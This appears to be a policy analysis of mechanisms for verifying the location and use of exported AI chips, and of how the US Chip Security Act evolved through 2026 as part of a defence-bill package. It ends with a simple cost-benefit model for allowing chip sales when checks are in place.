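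The total measures how much computing a customer bought, not what the customer did with it. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A limit on the total would do little to prevent those uses.

### How much the ratings can bear

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
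|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed-camera video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
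| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. For effectiveness, they considered three kinds of adversary: well-resourced organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips to forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" means even a moderately resourced actor could evade it alone. Maturity depends on whether anyone already uses the method, or something close to it, for export controls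 or another kind of verification. Intrusiveness depends on how much access the method needs to the owner's premises, systems or confidential information.

Some of the ratings seem too favorable. Brass and Aarne expected the location method to deter companies but made no such claim about well-resourced states, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of "high" against all three adversaries. The "not invasive" rating doesn't account for the path an owner must open through its firewall. An inspection deserves its "high" rating only if the inspector does more than read the stickers on the hardware.

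### Moving the condition into the chip

Most proposals for building conditions into AI chips draw on two reports from 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. The same hardware could let users prove claims about their work without handing over their data. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues, proposed licences that a chip can check offline and fixed groups of chips with little capacity to communicate outside the group.

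*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and others), which grew out of a 2024 workshop, takes up both sets of ideas and gives as much space to unsolved problems as to designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, FlexHEG, which would add a small supervising processor to each AI chip and seal the two in a protective enclosure.

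From the start, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to export markets if they built specified security features into their chips. This could include relaxing the presumption of denial on export licenses for lower-risk customers in China.

Many of the parts are already in wide use. Phones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and some video games use it to catch cheats. But these systems seldom have to withstand a skilled attacker who owns the machine and can take it apart. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the technology secure enough. It suggested starting with a firmware update, then making chips "tamper-evident", so that an inspector could see if someone had interfered with them. The eventual aim would be "tamper-proof" chips that need fewer inspections.

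New hardware also takes time to spread. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guessed that getting a change into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between 2030 and 2034. A firmware update could reach existing chips much sooner, but it could use only the security hardware those chips already contain.

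### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works for a set time, or until it has done a set amount of computing, and then stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence. This licence is a small digital file, separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is one that makes the chip stop unless it receives permission to continue. If the switch relied on a stop command instead, an owner who broke the rules would block the command, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip.

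The system needs three parts: a licence, a meter that records how much the chip is used, and a way to throttle the chip when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that the issuer signs with a private key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter, so it can reject forgeries. The licence also names one chip, so the owner cannot copy it to another, and carries a number that rises with each renewal, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

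The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. At 2 billion cycles a second, a chip completes about 16 quadrillion in 90 days of continuous use. A licence for that many would last longer on a chip that was often idle, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could leave chips unused to save up their allowance. A secure clock that measured calendar time would avoid this, but it would have to keep running when the chip had no power.

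Licences would help with chips that a location check cannot cover, such as those that disappear from a warehouse before anyone switches them on. Such a chip would stop working anywhere once its current licence ran out. The owner could load licences without connecting the chip to the internet, so the chip would not have to report its location or what it was being used for.

Companies already sell similar products, such as Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. For AI chips, the firmware version is closest to use because it would rely on "secure boot", a feature that lets a chip start only with firmware its manufacturer has signed. An attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to bypass secure boot by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks the signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure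 design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that would each check for a valid authorisation, so that a single well-aimed attack would not be enough.

The main drawback for the owner is the risk of losing a working machine. If licences lasted three months, an owner of 100,000 chips would need 400,000 licences a year. Software could handle the renewals, but a fault at the issuer, or a decision not to renew, could idle the whole data centre. Longer licences would reduce that risk but give a smuggler more time to use stolen chips.

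### Limits on linking chips together

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while many smaller jobs need only a few. A seller could therefore let a buyer have many chips but limit how many can work together.

In the "fixed set" version, the manufacturer assembles chips into pods, within which they can exchange data quickly but only slowly with anything outside. An "adjustable cap" would be more flexible. Each chip would check the identity of any chip that tried to connect to it and would communicate with only a limited number, which a regulator or other trusted authority could later raise or lower.

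To enforce either limit, the chips could encrypt the data they exchange and share the keys only with permitted partners. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the rest of the server, but it would probably need more hardware to do the same on NVLink, the much faster connection between Nvidia GPUs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, or less with dedicated circuits. O'Gara and colleagues say basic questions remain open, including which part of the system should enforce the limit and how to replace a broken chip in a fixed set without creating a way to cheat.

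An attacker might get round a cluster limit by altering only a few chips, whereas getting round a licence means defeating the protection on every chip. Developers often train a model by giving separate groups of chips different data and then averaging the adjustments each group proposes, so a handful of compromised chips could carry those averages between pods. Developers are also getting better at training across distant data centres with slower connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect this progress to weaken cluster limits and workload checks most, and to have little effect on licences or location checks.

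A generous limit might barely affect a buyer that rents out chips for small jobs, but the limit takes away much of the reason to buy if the buyer hopes to train its own large models. It could also cause trouble when an honest owner wants to reorganise a data centre or sell part of it.

### Proofs about the work

A workload proof would let an owner prove a specific fact about a computing job while keeping the rest private. An owner might prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, or that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month. Nvidia's current attestation service confirms which firmware a GPU is running, which is a much smaller claim.

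Petrie and colleagues propose that each chip attach a signed receipt to its results. If the receipts from three chips record X, Y and Z operations towards a model, the system can combine them into one receipt that shows only the total, and then into one that shows only that the total was below a limit. An outsider would see the last receipt without learning how the developer built the model.

Counting operations across several chips is difficult because the same operations can be counted twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. They propose that each chip instead keep a list of sources and the highest count received from each. For a million sources, the list would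 take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could also hide earlier work by presenting it as new outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect such data, or that the system delay its use. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting ten times.

The owner can prove that a data centre ran no secret jobs only by accounting for everything it did run. If the receipts for all known jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity, it had no capacity left for any others. This works only if the inspector knows about every chip, so it depends on the registries and inspections already described.

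Some versions could start with existing hardware. Many processors have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can sign a record of the software and data loaded into it, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been building tools of this kind. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version worked within one server but not across several, and a large training run needs far more than one. They also thought this approach would probably not withstand a sophisticated attacker with free access to the machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says AI work in data centres could be verified within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

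The owner would have to keep detailed records and might have to change how its developers work. If a chip cannot check a claim automatically, someone else has to look at the records, and the owner loses some of the privacy that the method was meant to provide. Some claims cannot be checked by any chip. Petrie and colleagues note that searching a computer system for weaknesses looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A workload proof could show that a Malaysian customer stayed under a computing limit, but not that its work was harmless.

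### FlexHEG

FlexHEG is an attempt to replace these separate mechanisms with a single hardware design whose conditions can be changed later through software. Its supervising "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the system, where it could observe and encrypt data going in and out. Depending on its instructions, it could verify location, produce workload proofs, require a licence or limit the size of a cluster. The processor's design would be public, so that buyers and rival governments could look for back doors.

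Petrie and Aarne think that the network card, which connects a server to others, may be the best place to start. Data between servers already passes through it, and a data centre can replace it without waiting for a new AI chip. The guarantee processor could repeat small samples of the AI chip's work to check that its records are accurate. A processor about 1/192 as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell chip would be useful for this.

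The enclosure is the harder part. A fine electrical mesh around the chip could detect someone cutting or drilling into it. The system could then erase the secret keys or, in a stricter version, destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. But a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting an attacker in. An enclosure around many chips would be quicker to design, but one failure could leave the owner with a sealed box that nobody should open. Petrie and Aarne believe state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

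Petrie and Aarne estimated that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and hoped to have it ready for wide use by 2027. A simpler enclosure that only showed signs of tampering might take one to three years. The full system is still far from qualifying for the near-term list that Avellar and Grunewald published in August 2026. For the owner's costs, Petrie and Aarne give targets rather than measured prices. They guess that the system could add 1% to 2% without being a significant burden, or about 5% if regulations required it. False alarms could cost more than the equipment, since one wrongly disabled chip can interrupt a job running on thousands of others.

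### Reporting and disabling

Some of these conditions only report on a chip, and the rest can also slow or stop it. With a reporting mechanism, officials can investigate, impose a fine or refuse the next sale if a location check fails or an inspector finds an empty rack, but the chips keep running. The clearest example of a disabling mechanism is an expiring licence. An enforced cluster limit also counts because it blocks jobs that the hardware could otherwise run.

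How much control a condition gives over the chips has little to do with how much it reveals about the buyer's work. An inspector may see a great deal and still have no power over the machines, while a licence can let its issuer turn them off without revealing anything about the work. A buyer who fears spying may therefore prefer different conditions from one who fears being cut off.

Several reporting mechanisms have a disabling twin that could run on much the same hardware:

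| What the mechanism covers | When it only reports | When it can disable | Could firmware make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip answers a landmark server | The chip stops or slows if it cannot confirm an allowed location | Yes, in principle |
| Cluster size | Chips record their connections | Chips block connections above a limit | Yes, if they already have suitable encryption |
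| Workload | The chip signs a record of a job | The chip blocks a job that breaks a rule | Yes, if the chip can check the rule itself |
| Premises, customers and cloud use | People examine equipment and records | No equivalent inside the chip | No |

A small change can turn a location check into a way to shut down chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a version of the delay-based check in which the chip must communicate with a landmark to keep working normally. Whoever runs the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages.

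Ordinary software cannot make the same change securely, because the owner can replace it. If a program signs records of one job, the owner can still run the next job without it. This also applies to monitoring software on the owner's machines, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The owner cannot replace firmware as freely, because a chip with secure boot starts only with versions that the manufacturer has signed. Many chips also have "rollback protection", which prevents the owner from returning to an earlier version after an update.

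The owner might decline the update. Petrie and Aarne say voluntary updates are enough for a system that only reports, because each report can include the version that produced it. They would make owners install new rules by using an expiring licence that also specifies the oldest firmware the chip may run. Once a chip needs such a licence, the issuer can add restrictions at every renewal, so a licence introduced only to stop smuggling could later include a cluster limit or a ban on certain jobs.

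An update could also remove a restriction, if whoever controls the firmware agreed to sign it. Owners could also choose to restrict their own chips. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets a rule on its chips for a fixed period, cannot cancel it early and can prove to others that it is in force. The chip can still block a job during that period.

Some powers depend on the hardware. No update can add a protective mesh or explosive material to a chip that left the factory without them. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. For most of the other mechanisms, a promise that a chip "only reports" applies only to its current firmware. The promise's value to a buyer depends on who can sign the next version and whether the buyer can refuse it.

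## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would make the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, require some form of check on AI chips sent abroad. Congress has not yet passed the bill, and its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025. Most of the changes gave the Secretary more choice over what the check should be.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the almost identical U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later, with three Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to approve a much-changed version, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported.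 Huizenga then redrafted it as an addition to the annual defence bill. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 28 June 2026.

### From location checks to a choice of methods

The 2025 bill would have required every covered chip to have location verification before export, starting no later than 180 days after the bill became law. The Secretary could have chosen the technique, but the chip itself would have had to support a location check.

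The version of the bill that the committee approved in late March 2026 and the June draft both let the Secretary choose from a list of methods. The Secretary can accept regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site, a company's attestation that all its chips are accounted for, ping-based location checks, or any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and any others the Secretary adds. On 3 March, FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that lobbies for the bill, still summarised it as requiring location verification before export.

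"Attestation" here means a company's statement, not a cryptographic proof from a chip. An American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This option would suit Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad and whose chips might never have to answer a landmark server. A Malaysian cloud company could use it only if the Secretary judged the company reliable, and the draft has no test for reliability.

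| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any approved method of showing that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report a chip in the wrong place, with the wrong user or tampered with | The final rule may require a report when a check fails to clear a chip |
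| Later, stronger mechanisms | The Secretary must require any judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
| Disabling chips | The Secretary must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | No such study, and a clause about kill switches |
| Waiver | None | Yes, on competitiveness and security grounds |

The June draft suits delay-based checks, which can rule out that a chip is in a forbidden country. But its basic requirement is narrower than the reporting duty in the 2025 bill. If an approved company in Kuala Lumpur passed its chips to an unapproved one across town, the 2025 bill would have required a licence holder that learned of this to tell BIS. The June draft has no equivalent duty, although the transfer might still break other export rules.

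The draft excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, and any chip inside the United States. The new requirement would cover a chip already abroad only if someone re-exported it or transferred it to a new holder, so the law would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

The methods on the list also vary widely in strength. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow chips or hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Under this wording, the Secretary could require surprise visits in the detailed rules, but could also accept an annual appointment. A smuggler could prepare for an appointment much more easily than for a random demand to produce 22 chips within two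 days.

### Who must act, and by when

The Act puts most of its direct duties on the Secretary, who would then write rules for companies. The June draft exempts manufacturers that do not design the chips they make, such as TSMC in Taiwan, but otherwise leaves open which companies the rules would cover. It instructs the Secretary to seek public comments on guidance about this. The rules could apply to Nvidia, the server maker, the exporter, the data-centre owner, or several of them.

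If the president signed the June draft on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

- 29 July 2027: the Secretary reports to Congress on which mechanisms to propose.
- 27 September 2027: the Secretary publishes draft rules.
- 31 December 2027: the final rules are due, and exported chips must have an approved mechanism.
- 31 December 2028: the Secretary reports on possible improvements, and does so again in each of the next three years.

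The Secretary could require stronger mechanisms within two years of completing any of those later assessments, so the last of these mechanisms could arrive as late as 2033. On the same assumption, the 2025 bill would have required location checks by 29 June 2027, six months earlier.

Rehman considers the new deadlines far too long and guesses that industry pressure lengthened them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. Nvidia already has software that estimates where its chips are, which gives the department less reason to wait. But the longer deadlines also allow more time for public comment, which matters if the rules will bind companies in dozens of countries.

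The change in the standard for checks could matter more than the deadlines. The committee version would have required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June draft requires only that they be consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress. A Secretary who recommended only yearly inventories could therefore satisfy much of the law with them. In both versions, the first checks must also use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce would have to leave less mature techniques, such as fingerprinting chips by their physical quirks, for the later stage.

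The rules could require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Slow internet connections would trigger many such reports if every failed ping counted. The draft deals with this by instructing the Secretary to allow reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism.

### Will checks lead to easier sales?

The sponsors originally presented the bill partly as a way to sell more chips. The 2025 version opened with a "sense of Congress" (a statement of opinion with no legal force) that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and let more foreign partners receive larger shipments with less delay.

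The June draft omits that statement. Instead, the Secretary's first report would have to include "any recommendations" for easing controls on chips that have security mechanisms. The Secretary might make none, and Congress would not have to act on any. The draft is still better for buyers in one respect, because the new deadline is 210 days, whereas the 2025 bill would not have required the Secretary to consider such recommendations until two years after enactment.

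Neither version entitles a buyer to anything for passing the checks. A company could report for five years that every chip is where it should be and still face the same licence requirement. Whether officials would reward the company in practice depends on why they restricted the sale, which the next section discusses.

The June draft would also let the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and companies. A trusted company in Japan might only have to submit inventories, while a new cloud company in Malaysia might have to accept location checks and visits. That would be a sensible use of limited inspection staff. But the Secretary could also consider foreign policy objectives, not just the risk of diversion, so two equally careful buyers could get different terms because of their governments' relations with the United States. The draft has no procedure for a buyer to apply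 for lighter terms.

The waiver would do even less for a buyer with a clean record. The Secretary could suspend any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but would have to conclude that:

- the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they were inconsistent with US national security interests; and
- existing export powers had not solved the problems caused by a large supply of foreign chips without such checks.

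The Secretary would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. If Huawei began selling large numbers of AI chips in Southeast Asia without tracking, for example, American companies could argue that the checks were driving customers away. A buyer would therefore be most likely to get a waiver if Nvidia faced a strong foreign competitor, since the buyer's own good behaviour would not count.

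Both versions would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. Delay-based checks need such a record. The 2025 bill would have let the Secretary demand information for the record only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June draft extends this power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips, which could include a security contractor at a data centre.

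The record might still miss the people who use the chips, because the draft does not define "end-user". In export licensing, the term usually means the company that receives the hardware. Under that meaning, the record would list Megaspeed but not Alibaba, which rented Megaspeed's servers. Export law's existing confidentiality rules would protect the information, but the draft sets no date for deleting it or for ending the checks.

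The Act would require the Secretary to explain how the rules could work in countries where companies must store certain data domestically, and to allow flexibility where necessary. That could make the checks easier for foreign governments to accept, though it would not give them any say in what the checks were.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) concludes that the committee version would lead BIS to deny more export licences, whereas the sponsors predicted greater flexibility. The office does not explain its reasoning, and it expects the change to expose very few additional people to penalties. Its estimate covers only the bill's budgetary effects, so it is weak evidence about whether Commerce might later ease controls. But it does suggest that the law's first effect would be to add a requirement that some applicants would not meet.

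### Does the bill forbid kill switches?

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the CAIS Action Fund replies that supporters want the same thing and that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features.

The June draft includes a rule of construction, an instruction about how to interpret the law. Under this rule, nothing in the chip section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would make a chip stop working outside an allowed area). The rule also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

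The bill would not order anyone to install a kill switch, but it also would not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. A prohibition would state that the Secretary may not require a disabling mechanism under this or any other law.

Another item in the same list preserves the government's other enforcement powers under export law. BIS already attaches conditions to licences. If it has the power to require a disabling mechanism as one of those conditions, the Chip Security Act would not take that power away.

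The Act might even give a future Secretary a new way to require licences that expire, though it does not direct the Secretary to do so. In the later assessments, the Secretary must examine any method considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and may then require improved or additional mechanisms. A future Secretary could argue that an expiring licence is such a mechanism because it would prevent unauthorised use.

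Exporters could reply, with good reason, that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it wanted the Secretary to be able to demand them. But they might struggle to get a court to consider that argument, because the June draft extends to the chip rules a part of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging government agencies. A foreign buyer would be in an even weaker position.

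The bill's history somewhat supports the CAIS Action Fund's reading. The 2025 version had no clause about kill switches and required the Secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, as well as ways to check their workloads. The June draft omits both studies. Its sponsors have moved away from mechanisms that disable chips and towards ones that only report.

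They have also specified that the Act should not be read as requiring hardware changes for location checks. That offers little protection against later changes, since a firmware update alone could turn some location checks into geographic locks. An outright ban on disabling mechanisms, or a right to refuse later updates, would do more to reassure a buyer worried about being cut off, but the June draft includes neither.

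### The sponsors, the industry and the cost

Republicans have mostly defended the bill as a security measure. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga told Ripon Advance that the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology. Neither man promised foreign buyers more chips in these statements.

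The chip industry has opposed the bill, partly over feasibility. That objection was stronger against the 2025 version, which would have given companies six months to provide location verification on every covered chip. Under the June draft, a company that could not make ping-based checks work might be able to use audits instead.

Nvidia's private view also seems to have differed from the industry's public position. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told Representative Bill Foster, an original co-sponsor, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it is consistent with Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States.

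That does not show whether the checks would withstand a government with physical access to the chips. The June draft calls for the later assessments to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. That estimate would be more useful than further debate about whether tracking is possible, but the Secretary would not have to provide it until two years after the bill became law.

The direct cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2.4 million a year, a little over 1% of the agency's 2025 budget. The employees would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The budget office does not mention teams of inspectors or a network of landmark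 servers in its estimate, so companies would presumably have to do most of the checking.

The office concludes that the bill's mandates on the private sector would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. But because nobody is entitled to an export licence, conditions for getting one do not legally count as mandates. The conclusion therefore covers only the cost of answering Commerce's requests for information. It leaves out the firmware, audits and location checks that licence holders might have to pay for.

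### A package with a ban in it

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Williams (2026) reported in July that the House had approved its version by 216 votes to 212, in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That month, senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. Chow (2026) called the move a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

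One of the other measures is the AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks secured a place for in the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The other is the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale of the most essential chipmaking machines to China and other countries of concern, according to the House China Select Committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The same statement lists a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report export violations, one of the measures CNAS had recommended to combat smuggling.

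The most detailed account of the negotiated terms comes from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who draws on reporting by Bloomberg:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
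| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan; give allies 150 days to align their controls; require US permission to service restricted machines in China |

The reference to inventory monitoring suggests that the negotiators still allow a choice of methods, but it is too short to show what they have done with the waiver or the kill-switch clause.

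In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the package's China provisions, including the AI Overwatch Act. Similar lobbying had worked in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, helped keep another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's defence bill.

The politics shifted in November, when a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December, Huang reversed his earlier denials and acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, ordered Nvidia to preserve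 its records on the subject (Williams and Cirrone, *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*, 2026).

Scott's support may have removed the last obstacle to including the three measures. Faisal describes him as the final lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reports only that Scott had "signaled his support" for the first time. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released the final text. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and the president had to sign it.

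If the package passes, it will introduce both checks on chips and a ban. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, told the hearing that the United States should not send chips to China and that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A Chinese company could not get a Blackwell chip even if it agreed to have the chip tracked. It might still be able to buy an H200, but Congress could block the licence even after BIS had accepted the buyer's terms. Buyers in other countries would face the new checks on top of any existing licence requirement, including the one BIS imposed on much of Southeast Asia in November.

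If the MATCH Act slowed China's production of AI chips, Huawei would have fewer to sell abroad. Commerce would then be less likely to find that there is a large supply of unchecked foreign chips, which the June draft requires for a waiver.

The ban might end before the checks had produced much evidence. If both took effect on the last day of 2026, with the deadlines in the June draft, the ban could lapse at the end of June 2028, six months after the checks became compulsory. None of the reported terms would make a decision to lift the ban depend on the checks' findings.

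## When does checking make a sale better than a ban?

A ban on selling AI chips to China fails if buyers elsewhere can pass their chips on, so a government that cannot tell where chips go tends to restrict those buyers too. According to Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, the first American controls, in 2022, covered only China and a few other countries under arms embargoes. By January 2025 the rules covered all but 18 countries, partly because evidence of smuggling kept growing. The newly restricted countries included Iceland and Colombia, which Burga does not count among the suspected smuggling routes.

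If officials could confirm where chips were, they would have less reason to restrict whole countries. Brass and Aarne suggested in 2024 that technology to prevent diversion could support trade by reducing the need for country-wide bans and licence requirements. The CAIS Action Fund promises that checks would let American companies export more chips while BIS concentrated on catching smugglers. AI Frontiers adds that checks could ease sales to "swing states", countries on good terms with both the United States and China.

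The bill's main sponsor, Senator Tom Cotton, has also argued that better security would let the country keep expanding access to its technology (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). Later that year, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025) suggested that chips sent to Malaysia get priority customs clearance if they had anti-diversion mechanisms. That was a small reward, because most Malaysian buyers could already import chips without a licence.

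Burga proposed a more substantial trade. Under the rules of January 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would have cut this limit to 200 in riskier countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. Chipmakers would have had to prove that the features worked, for example by hiring people to attack them. The government has since repealed the January 2025 rules, but it could still set a tighter limit for unchecked chips than for checked ones. This would reward checking without necessarily giving buyers more than they had before.

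GeoComply, which sells location technology, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, make a similar case in *The Chip Security Act: Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026), citing financial sanctions as a precedent. The US Treasury recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and American agencies have fined companies billions of dollars for serving them. A payment company that knows where its customers are can block a few countries and serve the rest. It can also cut off a customer as soon as a check fails, which a chip seller usually cannot do.

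GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* is a sales page offering delay-based checks to chip exporters. The company would profit if governments required these checks, so its technical claims deserve some scrutiny. Its joint report states that nobody can make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. That is true if the distance limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum and the chip's key stays secret, but not for tighter estimates based on ordinary internet delays. Brass and Aarne warn that a smuggler could defeat these estimates by leasing a private fibre line, which would carry signals faster than the public internet. They estimate that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is little compared with the value of a thousand chips.

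### A seller's model

A simple model shows what the checks would have to achieve. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a sale, and let:

- b be the benefit of the sale to the seller's country;
- p be the probability that the buyer diverts the chips;
- h be the harm if the buyer does so;
- q be the share of diversions that checks prevent.

Without checks, the expected harm is p × h. Checks leave 1 − q of it, so the government should sell when:

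b > p(1 − q)h

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let b = 1, p = 0.2 and h = 8. Without checks, the expected harm is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the benefit, so the government refuses the sale. The sale breaks even if checks prevent a share q = 1 − b/(ph) = 1 − 1/1.6 of diversions, or 37.5%. If checks prevent 60%, the expected harm falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 8 = 0.64, and the sale goes ahead with a net gain of 0.36.

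Checks can therefore justify a sale even if many smugglers get past them, but they change the decision only for buyers of moderate risk. With the same b and h, checks that prevent 60% of diversions make the difference only when p is between 12.5% and about 31%. A buyer with a 10% chance of diverting the chips would get them without checks, because the expected harm of 0.8 is less than b, while a buyer with a 40% chance would be refused even with checks, because the expected harm of 1.28 would still exceed b.

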